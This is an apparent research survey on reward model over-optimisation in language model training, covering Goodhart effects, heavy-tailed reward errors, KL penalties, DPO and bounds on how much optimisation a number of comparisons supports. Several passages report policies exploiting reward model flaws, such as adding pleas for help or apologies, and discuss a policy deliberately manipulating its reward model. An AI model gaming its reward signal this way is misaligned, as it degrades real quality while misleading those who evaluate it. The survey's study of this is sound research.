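In *Argumentative Reward Learning*, Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022) trained two reward models for a simulated maze. Both used the same 200 human preferences, and one also used extra preferences inferred from those 200. Both models were right on about 89% of held-out comparisons. After 15 minutes of training, the policy trained with one model finished at an average distance of 0.93 from the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the policy trained with the other finished at 0.50. Distance is an imperfect measure in a maze because the right path may lead away from the goal at first.

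For language models, the number of comparisons needed depends heavily on the optimiser. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can pick the one good response among four, in areas such as mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on it, then used each to pick the best of 16 responses on a separate set of tasks. The benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance on those tasks. This is strong evidence that the benchmark predicts how well a reward model guides a light search, since picking the best of 16 shifts the language model's output distribution by at most 1.8 nats of KL divergence.

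Scores on the same benchmark were much less predictive of results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a policy against each of 17 reward models. Very low scores were somewhat predictive of a poor policy, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy because they were built from a different language model than the policy was. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a successful reward model to their own language model.

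*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of whether reward models can follow an individual user's tastes, did worse even for best-of-N. It reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning, and lower figures for two rival benchmarks. All of these are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six reward models were compared. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily be chance.

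In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, training four small language models against each of 13 reward models and measuring the improvement with a separate gold reward model. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured accuracy on the training prompts, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain the weak relationship.

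Part of the explanation is that accuracy counts every wrong ordering equally. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if its score is above the policy's current average, and less likely if it is below. Ranking two bad responses in the wrong order usually does no harm, because the policy moves away from both.

Some errors in a reward model even help training. Shang and colleagues give an example in which the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the policy already produces the mediocre response far more often than the best one, training on the true rewards initially makes it produce the mediocre response nearly every time, and this can last for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy learns to produce the best one directly.

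Shang and colleagues then changed the accuracy measure to ignore wrong orderings in which every rejected response scores below the policy's average. The new measure usually predicted the improvement better, but its correlations were still below 0.4.

They also proved that errors on sufficiently rare responses make almost no difference to reinforcement learning. But the guarantee's limit on how common those responses can be falls exponentially with training time, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

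## Why optimising a learned score selects its errors

An option can get a high proxy reward because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. An optimiser that uses only the score selects for both. Errors do harm only when they differ between options, and the amount of harm depends on how the errors are distributed.

### Independent Gaussian noise

Suppose each option's true reward V has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where the error X has the same distribution and is independent of V, so U has variance 2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the highest proxy reward among 1,000 options averages 3.24 · √2 = 4.58.

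V and X enter the sum in the same way, so on average each contributes half of the winner's score. The winner's true reward and error therefore both average 2.29, although the errors of all 1,000 options average zero. Selecting on the true reward would have given an average true reward of 3.24.

Gao and colleagues give the formula for unequal variances:

average of V when U = u is u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

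The fraction is a positive constant, so the true reward rises whenever the proxy reward does. Noise of this kind wastes part of the search but cannot by itself make the true reward fall. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the same in *Whether or Where?* for best-of-N with any independent error whose density is log-concave.

More comparisons reduce the waste. If four times as many comparisons cut the error variance from 1 to 0.25, the true gain from best-of-1,000 rises from 2.29 to 2.90. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests correcting the scores by Bayes' rule as the easy answer to this problem. With an error variance of 1, that means halving every score. The winner's score becomes an accurate forecast, but the same option still wins. The correction changes the choice only if some scores are more uncertain than others, because the more uncertain scores shrink more.

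Gao and colleagues did see the true reward fall in their experiments, so Gaussian noise alone cannot explain their results. The true reward can fall when the errors have heavier tails than the true reward, or when they grow as options move away from the ones people compared.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose half of all options are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). By Bayes' rule, the odds that an option with proxy reward u is good equal the error density at u − 1 divided by the error density at u. The table gives the probability that the option is good for three kinds of error: Gaussian with standard deviation 1, Laplace with scale 1 (an exponential tail), and Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed.

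| Proxy reward | Gaussian | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Under the Gaussian, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so a score of 10 is strong evidence that the option is good. Under Student's t, it is only 1.5 times rarer, so the same score is weak evidence. In the Student's t column, best-of-10 returns a good option about 73% of the time, best-of-100 66% and best-of-1,000 59%. As the number of options increases, the rate approaches 50%, the same as choosing at random.

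Gui and colleagues prove that these three patterns hold generally when the true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it. Best-of-N approaches the best possible true reward with Gaussian error, plateaus with Laplace error, and eventually returns to the reference policy's average with heavy-tailed error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines the outcome. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful, which roughly matches the distinction between a plateau and over-optimisation.

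A heavy tail also defeats the usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a divergence as close to zero as one likes. To build one, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average proxy reward, and the divergence is roughly

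(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(U > t) ).

Suppose P(U > t) = 1/t³, c = 10 and t = 10,000. The new policy produces a vastly overrated response once in 1,000 times, which raises its average proxy reward by 10 or more with a divergence of only 0.02 nats. The other 999 responses are as good as before, so the true reward hardly changes. With a Gaussian tail, the logarithm in the divergence grows like t²/2, so raising the threshold increases the divergence needed for the same gain in proxy reward.

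The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one for 1% of responses would have raised the average score by 0.026 and used 13 nats. They therefore suspect that the declines seen in language models come from errors that depend on the true reward.

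However, if the errors are heavy-tailed, a true reward that is rising at N = 512 can still fall at larger N. Gui and colleagues simulated Student's t errors with 30 degrees of freedom, for which the true reward must eventually return to the average, and it was still rising at N = 512.

### Errors that grow away from the compared options

Suppose summaries differ only in length, and x is a summary's length in standard deviations from the average, with a normal distribution. Readers like longer summaries up to a point:

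V = x − (x² − 1)/4.

This peaks at x = 2 and averages zero over all summaries. A reward model that can only fit a straight line learns that longer is better, so let its score be U = x. Its error is (x² − 1)/4, which is small for ordinary summaries and grows with the square of the distance from them.

This proxy puts two summaries in the right order whenever their x values add up to less than 4, which is true of 99.8% of random pairs. The proxy with Gaussian noise gets only 75% of pairs right.

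| N | Proxy, noise | True, noise | Proxy, length | True, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 | −0.82 |

The proxy that fails is the far more accurate one. With a million draws, it returns summaries almost five standard deviations longer than average, and readers like these less than a summary picked at random. The proxy's error pushes the true reward below average, whereas independent heavy-tailed noise can only bring it back to average.

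The error can also be larger for bad options than for good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more. In a small sample the higher average usually wins, and in a large one the wider spread does. For normally distributed scores, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

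N = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²) ),

where μ is the mean score of each group and σ its standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, a gap of 1.5 between the means puts the crossing near N = 90. A gap of 2 moves it to about 3,000. The formula is a first approximation and does not give the exact N at which accuracy peaks.

Gui and colleagues model the error as Gaussian at every level of true reward, with a spread that varies by level. As N grows, best-of-N returns options from whichever level has the widest spread. If that level is below average, the result is worse than random choice. In one of their simulated failures, the proxy's rank accuracy was still 82.8%. Such declines seem uncommon in practice. Among real pools of answers to questions with checkable solutions, Gui and colleagues found only a few, all in code generation.

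Wahi (2026) explains in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a policy's distance from the reference policy does not determine how much harm to expect. A policy can move far without harm if the scores stay accurate in that direction, but a short move is enough to cause harm if a serious error is nearby.

### The four kinds of Goodhart effect

All of this falls under *Goodhart's law*, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four kinds. Collecting more comparisons helps with some of these much more than with others.

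The *regressional* kind is the Gaussian noise example, in which selecting for the proxy also selects for noise. More comparisons steadily reduce this effect, but some of it remains as long as the proxy is inexact.

*Extremal* effects arise when the optimiser reaches options for which the learned relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The first is a model fitted to too little data or too simple for the real relationship, like the straight line for length. More random comparisons would not move that line. A more flexible model could learn the curve, but slowly, because the longer summary is worse in only about one random pair in 430. It would learn much faster from comparisons between very long summaries. The second cause is a change of regime, such as a website cutting off summaries beyond a certain length, which no number of comparisons between shorter summaries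 would reveal.

In a *causal* effect, the optimiser changes something that accompanies quality without causing it. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding adds no information. Best-of-N can only choose among answers that the reference policy would write anyway, and some of the long ones will be informative, whereas reinforcement learning can teach the policy to pad. More comparisons of ordinary answers repeat the misleading correlation between length and quality, but comparing an answer with a padded copy of itself would break it.

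The *adversarial* kind involves another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly untrue, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. The equivalent here would be a policy that deliberately manipulates the reward model. Comparisons collected in advance protect least against this kind, since the agent can look for whatever errors remain. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for such manipulation and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for more capable ones. They attributed most of the fall in true reward they saw to extremal effects.

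### Overfitting and over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues note that overfitting is a case of Goodhart's law. The proxy is performance on a finite set of examples, and the goal is performance in general. Training finds parameters that fit chance features of the sample, much as best-of-N selects options that score well because of chance errors in the reward model.

Held-out pairs reveal overfitting but not over-optimisation, because an optimiser changes the distribution of options on which the reward model is used. The straight-line model of length doesn't overfit: unlimited comparisons would produce the same ranking, and its accuracy is 99.8% on both old and new pairs. But the winners of two separate best-of-1,000 searches are both almost certainly past the peak at x = 2, where the longer option is worse, so the model misranks practically every such pair.

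The usual remedies for overfitting, such as stopping the reward model's training earlier or adding more comparisons from the same source, would therefore not help, because the model would still fit a straight line. A less intensive search would help, as would a more flexible model trained on comparisons of the options the search finds.

Held-out tests give some information about over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out loss are about equally robust to over-optimisation under best-of-1,000 sampling, whether the low loss came from more comparisons or a larger network. Those reward models all learned from the same kind of data, so their losses are easier to compare than those of reward models from different developers.

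### When the space of outcomes is very large

With independent heavy-tailed noise, the worst result is an average option. An average summary is only a minor disappointment, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that an average outcome could be a disaster when a highly capable AI is acting in the world. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and do little harm, but a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal would bring about an arbitrary outcome from the enormous range within its power, and most of those outcomes are far worse for people than the present.

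They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between these two cases. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the same researchers refine the two reference points. *Baseline value* is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and *orthogonal value* is the value of what happens when events are unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase ends up slightly below the baseline, while an agent that comes close to the orthogonal value has undone most of what people had built up.

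The main theorem of the earlier paper gives the minimum information about people's preferences that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. In the simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability q, independently of the others. The agent can reach only one in L outcomes, and the designer does not know which ones when fixing the proxy. This is like sorting all outcomes into L random groups and then making one group reachable. The agent picks the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group. For the pick to be safe, the proxy must put a safe outcome at the top of nearly every group, and what it contains about one group is no help with another. A probability s of a safe pick requires at least

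L · [ s·log₂(s/q) + (1−s)·log₂((1−s)/(1−q)) ] bits.

If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, L is a million and s is 90%, the minimum is 8.5 million bits. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so this would take at least 8.5 million comparisons. The number grows in proportion to L. Marklund and colleagues suggest that L could be in the millions or billions for a coding agent that maintains and runs a company's software.

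The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of independence, under which learning about one outcome gives no information about any other. Reward models are useful because they generalise, so the theorem gives no usable count for summaries, whose quality depends on features they share. Marklund and colleagues extend it to clusters of similar outcomes with the same reward, and argue that the requirement stays enormous if the outcomes in a cluster tend to be reachable or unreachable together. The extension still assumes that learning about one cluster gives no information about another. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment well enough to maximise the proxy fully, and that nobody updates the proxy while it does so.

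Weaker optimisation gives a much more hopeful result. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some strength of KL-penalised optimisation do better than the best policy chosen without any information. They call this *Goldilocks' law*. The proof assumes only that some uninformed policies are better than others. It does not determine how strong the optimisation should be. Aouad and colleagues study that question with a similar model that limits the number of comparisons and the KL divergence separately.

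## Over-optimisation as measured in experiments

Theory doesn't settle whether quality levels off or falls when an optimiser pushes harder against a learned reward model, because that depends on the errors real reward models make. Researchers have therefore optimised against reward models well past the point where it helps and judged the quality of the results. Early tests used human judges, while most later ones used simulated judges, which cost far less.

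### Summaries judged by people

Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train several policies against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. The reward model had learned from about 47,000 human comparisons of summaries. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with ones written by the people who wrote the posts.

Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, labellers liked them less and less while the reward model kept predicting improvement, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. The policy moved 3.8 nats from the reference policy with a penalty coefficient of 0.10, 9.4 nats with 0.07, and 19.0 nats with 0.05. The most heavily optimised policy moved about 250 nats.

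That last policy wrote strange summaries. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". All eight published samples include the phrase "negatively effecting" and the word "pls", usually in a plea for help at the end. The summaries still convey the gist of the posts.

The pleas probably exploit a flaw that showed up in a separate test. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not normally ask for advice. Their final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher about two times in three, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so about one time in four. Most posts in the training data came from forums about relationships and advice, where such a question often belongs.

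The reward model's training data also contained very few optimised summaries. Only about 5% of the comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy had moved just 1.8 nats. The most optimised source was a best-of-63 policy, at 3.2 nats. At 250 nats, the reward model was scoring a kind of text that was absent from its training data.

Distance alone does not explain the damage, however. Stiennon and colleagues' final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, trained against a later reward model, moved 18 nats, and people preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. A larger policy moved 14 nats and did better still. Its reward model agreed with labellers on 62% of pairs of summaries from this larger policy, down from 70% on pairs from the policy before optimisation. But agreement among the labellers also fell by a similar amount, from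 71% to 60%. The optimised summaries were harder to tell apart, and nothing suggests that the reward model had failed by then.

Human judges also evaluated best-of-N summaries. At the same average proxy reward, best-of-N and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality, although reinforcement learning had moved further in KL divergence. When the optimisation target was ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models.

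### Gao and colleagues' simulated labeller

Measuring a whole curve of true reward with human judges would take a very large number of judgments, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to written instructions, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the better one. The researchers kept 10,000 pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of the rest.

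The policy, usually a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, then optimised each proxy by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning. The gold model scored the results on a scale where the reference policy averages 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell.

This pattern forms a smooth curve only when averaged over many questions, and individual questions often don't follow it neatly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy choosing from ten draws picked "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws it picked an answer about a tornado, at −0.34, and with 30,000 a long-winded answer about potholes, at 0.55. Few people would rate the pothole answer above the sponge, as the gold model did.

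### Where the two curves peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the average gold score. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to each method:

best-of-N: R = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·log d).

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two formulas. Roughly, α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors bring it back down.

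For best-of-N, the slope of the curve is α − 2β·d. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β).

(One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but this is the position of the peak, not its height.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β·log d, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = β·d.

Dividing each curve by its peak removes both coefficients. The table shows how much of the best possible gain remains if the optimiser stops too early or too late.

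| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Both curves are fairly flat near the top, so a rough estimate of the stopping point is good enough. Under the formulas, best-of-N loses its whole gain at four times the peak divergence, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. But best-of-N rarely gets that far, because it would need too many draws. If its peak is at 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws, losing the whole gain would take 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. Reinforcement learning has no similar limit, because more training steps keep moving the policy.

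A better reward model also improves the result before the peak. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-N. The peak is then at 4 nats, with a gain of 1. Halving β moves the peak to 16 nats and doubles its height, though few people could draw enough samples to reach it. It also raises the gain at 4 nats from 1 to 1.5.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data on up to 1,000 draws, then ran an experiment with 60,000, and the formula predicted the result well. Their formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of optimisation, but they kept it because the alternatives fitted worse.

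With the data held at 90,000 comparisons, larger reward models gave higher peaks. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so researchers can predict how well a larger reward model would do before training a policy against it. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so almost all of the benefit came from a smaller β.

### How the number of comparisons changed the result

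With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance, and optimising against them brought little gain. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

Surprisingly, larger reward models did not pass the threshold much earlier. Gao and colleagues warned that this contradicted some of their other internal results and could be a quirk of the set-up. The 2,000 figure was also measured with error-free labels. If a quarter of the labels were wrong (p = 0.25), the 1/(1 − 2p)² rule from active ranking would imply about 8,000 comparisons, although nobody has shown that the rule holds for reward models near this threshold.

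One possible explanation was that a reward model simply needs a minimum number of training steps. To test this, the researchers trained some reward models for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons, which takes as many steps as one pass over 8,000. The table gives the average loss on held-out pairs.

| Training data | Held-out loss |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
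| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

Repeating the data improved the loss about 7% as much as using four times as much data did. It made no difference to the gold score after optimisation, while the extra comparisons raised that score substantially. So the reward models lacked information that more training on the same answers could not supply. Gao and colleagues deliberately chose dataset sizes on either side of the threshold, where new data help most. Malik and colleagues' results suggest that a second pass may help more with tens of thousands of comparisons.

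Beyond the threshold, more comparisons raised the gold score and narrowed the gap between the proxy and gold scores. But α and β varied less regularly with the number of comparisons than with the size of the reward model. The 2022 results therefore show that more data allow more optimisation, but they do not provide a formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues set out to find one in 2026, using up to 300,000 comparisons.

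### KL penalties and policy size

Gao and colleagues left out the KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. Adding one made the policy stop moving sooner, much as ending training early would have, but did not change the gold score at any given divergence. It raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, so the proxy overstated the gold score by more. The researchers cautioned that the penalty's effect might be sensitive to the training settings.

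In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and they used 46,000 prompts to train the proxies. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to approximate the rate at which human labellers disagree. With these noisy labels and a single reward model, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 prevented over-optimisation but significantly reduced performance. When they cautiously combined several reward models, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough.

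The two findings are compatible. If a penalty only determines where on the curve the policy stops, a penalty strong enough to rule out a fall may well stop the policy before the peak.

Policy size made little difference to over-optimisation when Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is some reassurance that larger policies don't exploit a reward model's mistakes sooner, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only two policies, both small by 2026 standards.

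Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy reward, as Stiennon and colleagues had found with human judges. In that comparison, reinforcement learning raised the gold score less at first but reached a higher peak.

### Label noise and human feedback

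Unlike people, Gao and colleagues' gold model never contradicted itself. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how much this difference matters. They collected 10,000 human comparisons of responses to instructions and built two kinds of simulated labeller for the same task. One was the language model GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt, and the other was a pool of 13 differently prompted labellers, with a quarter of their answers reversed at random.

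When Dubois and colleagues optimised against reward models trained on human labels, the win rate rose and then fell. This did not happen with GPT-4's labels, even though GPT-4 agreed with people about as often (65%) as people agreed with each other (66%). The rise and fall did appear with labels from the noisy pool. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that Dubois and colleagues' best-of-N results with 25% label noise got worse beyond N = 16.

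Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation even with error-free labels, so label noise is not its only cause. Their proxies were smaller than the gold model, though, and could not copy it exactly even from error-free labels. Dubois and colleagues' results suggest that, with 10,000 comparisons, noise can determine whether optimising hard against a reward model leads to over-optimisation. A team that tests its process on a consistent simulated labeller may therefore greatly overestimate how hard it can optimise with human labels.

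### Training on preferences without a reward model

Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons. The best known is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. It uses the fact that a policy which maximises a reward minus a KL penalty has a simple relation to that reward. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the reward of response y is

β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

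where β is now the strength of the penalty. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood and trains the policy as if it were the reward model. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation occurs even when there is no separate proxy for the policy to exploit. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of forum-post summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven penalty strengths for each combination of model size and method, then used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

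Under all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. The smallest policy began to over-optimise almost at once. The largest policy was more robust, and with IPO its win rate declined little or not at all.

With weak penalties, the largest policies often performed best after a quarter of the data, or about 23,000 comparisons, and got worse over the remaining 69,000. In DPO, every comparison is also a step of optimisation, so adding data gives the policy more information but also moves it further from the reference policy, and the second effect can outweigh the first. The result therefore need not contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that more comparisons help. With a separate reward model, a team can choose the number of comparisons and the amount of optimisation independently.

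Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons, one favouring the first response over the second and the other the reverse. The training loss depends only on the relative probabilities the policy gives these two responses. A policy that splits its output evenly between them fits the data perfectly, but so does one that produces the third response almost every time and splits the rest evenly. The data don't rule this out because they contain no comparisons involving the third response.

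In a small artificial task with a single recorded preference, all three methods also shifted substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. In language models, the probability of the preferred response often falls during training along with that of the rejected one. Some of this decline is necessary for improvement. In the summarisation tests, the win rate rose as the preferred responses became less likely, then fell once their probability had dropped too far.

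The usual training statistics did not predict the decline. For DPO and SLiC, a policy's win rate was almost unrelated to how accurately its implied scores predicted people's choices. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger policies did better on both. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well, so the data confirm that win rates rise and then fall but don't determine the exact curve. With 256 test prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. *RePO* (2025) extends the analysis to a method without a reference policy, and measures optimisation by the average gap between the implied scores of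 preferred and rejected responses. GPT-4 is again the judge.

The main experiments differ in who supplied the training labels and who judged the outcome.

| Work | Labels from | Judged by | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | People | People | 47,000 |
| Gao and colleagues | Gold model | Gold model | Up to 90,000 |
| Dubois and colleagues | People or simulated labellers | People or simulated labellers | 10,000 |
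| Coste and colleagues | Gold model | Gold model | 46,000 |
| Rafailov and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | 92,000 |

Human judges have confirmed that quality can rise and then fall, but the exact curves, the 2,000-comparison threshold and the results on KL penalties all come from gold models. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. If its judgements differ from those of the people who supplied the labels, a policy could be scored worse by GPT-4 while still improving by the labellers' standards.

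### Newer models and declines that averages hide

The 2020 and 2022 experiments used GPT-3-era language models, and their coefficients are now mainly of historical interest. Newer models have shown the same rise and fall, though mostly in small simulated tests. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found over-optimisation using a gold model and reports that it shrank over repeated rounds of labelling, with little further improvement after the third.

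*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) used a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters to write film reviews, and a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. Best-of-N became less reliable on hard prompts as N grew. If a policy rarely writes a good response to a prompt, extra samples mostly give the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one. Using the same N for every prompt may therefore set it too high for hard prompts and too low for the rest.

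Reward models still learn to favour superficial features. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that gave high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy can add an apology to almost any answer, just as Stiennon and colleagues' policy added a plea for help.

Over-optimisation can make one kind of failure more common even while average performance improves. *CriticHack* (2026) studies simulated robots whose policies optimise a learned visual reward, and measures success from the simulator's state, without using the reward. As optimisation continued, the robots completed their task more often, but one kind of failure also became more common. A gold score that averaged over all outcomes could have kept rising throughout. Similarly, a summarisation policy could improve in average quality while inventing facts more often, and labellers who only pick the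 better of two summaries might not notice.

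## How much optimisation a given number of comparisons supports

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons allow more optimisation, but their coefficients varied too irregularly with the amount of data to give a formula. Aouad and colleagues derived a formula in September 2026. In their model, the best possible gain in true reward grows with the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The gain therefore grows very slowly with more data, and once the KL budget is the larger of the two, increasing it further adds nothing.

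### The model

Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, which is the largest average divergence allowed between the optimised policy and the reference policy. The model has a fixed stock of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is usable for a given prompt with probability p. A response has the same reward for every prompt where it is usable, so comparisons on old prompts can help with a new one.

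The designer fixes the M pairs without seeing any answers, so the theorem does not cover active selection. The answers are either always correct or follow the Bradley-Terry model. A new prompt then arrives, and the policy uses the answers to pick a response that the prompt admits. The reference policy picks without any knowledge of the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The gain, Δ, is the average true reward of the optimised policy's choice minus μ. Aouad and colleagues prove that

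Δ ≤ σ · √( 2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)) ).

### Why the KL budget limits the gain

The bound combines two separate limits. The first comes from a standard inequality in information theory. If a policy moves K nats from the reference policy, the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most

K + log(average of e^f under the reference policy).

Let f be t times the chosen response's reward above μ, where t is any positive number. The reference policy ignores the rewards, so under it the reward of the chosen response is an ordinary Gaussian draw, and the logarithm equals t²σ²/2. This gives t·Δ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

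Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

This half of the proof doesn't need the rewards to be independent of one another. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) has a similar result for data analysts who choose which of several estimates to report. It bounds the bias from that choice using the mutual information between the choice and the estimates.

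*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) confirms that a perfect reward model can reach the limit exactly when rewards are Gaussian. Multiplying each response's probability by e^(r/λ), where r is its reward, and rescaling raises the average reward by σ²/λ. This uses K = σ²/(2λ²) nats, so the gain is σ√(2K). Best-of-N comes close. With N = 1,000, choosing by the true reward uses 5.91 nats and gains 3.24σ, compared with a limit of 3.44σ. In the paper's tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-N nearly reached the limit calculated for each task, while DPO and two reinforcement learning methods fell well short. Someone who trains a policy may therefore get much less from K nats than the formula allows.

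### Why the comparisons limit the gain

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because rewards are independent, the comparison results give no information about any other response, whose expected reward is still μ. Let Z be the amount by which the reward of the best admissible response among those compared exceeds μ, or zero if none exceeds it. The gain then can't exceed the average of Z.

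A prompt admits at most 2pM of the compared responses on average. For any positive t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over those responses, where R is a response's reward. Each term averages e^(t²σ²/2), so

average of e^(tZ) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).

The average of tZ is at most the logarithm of the left-hand side. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

Δ ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

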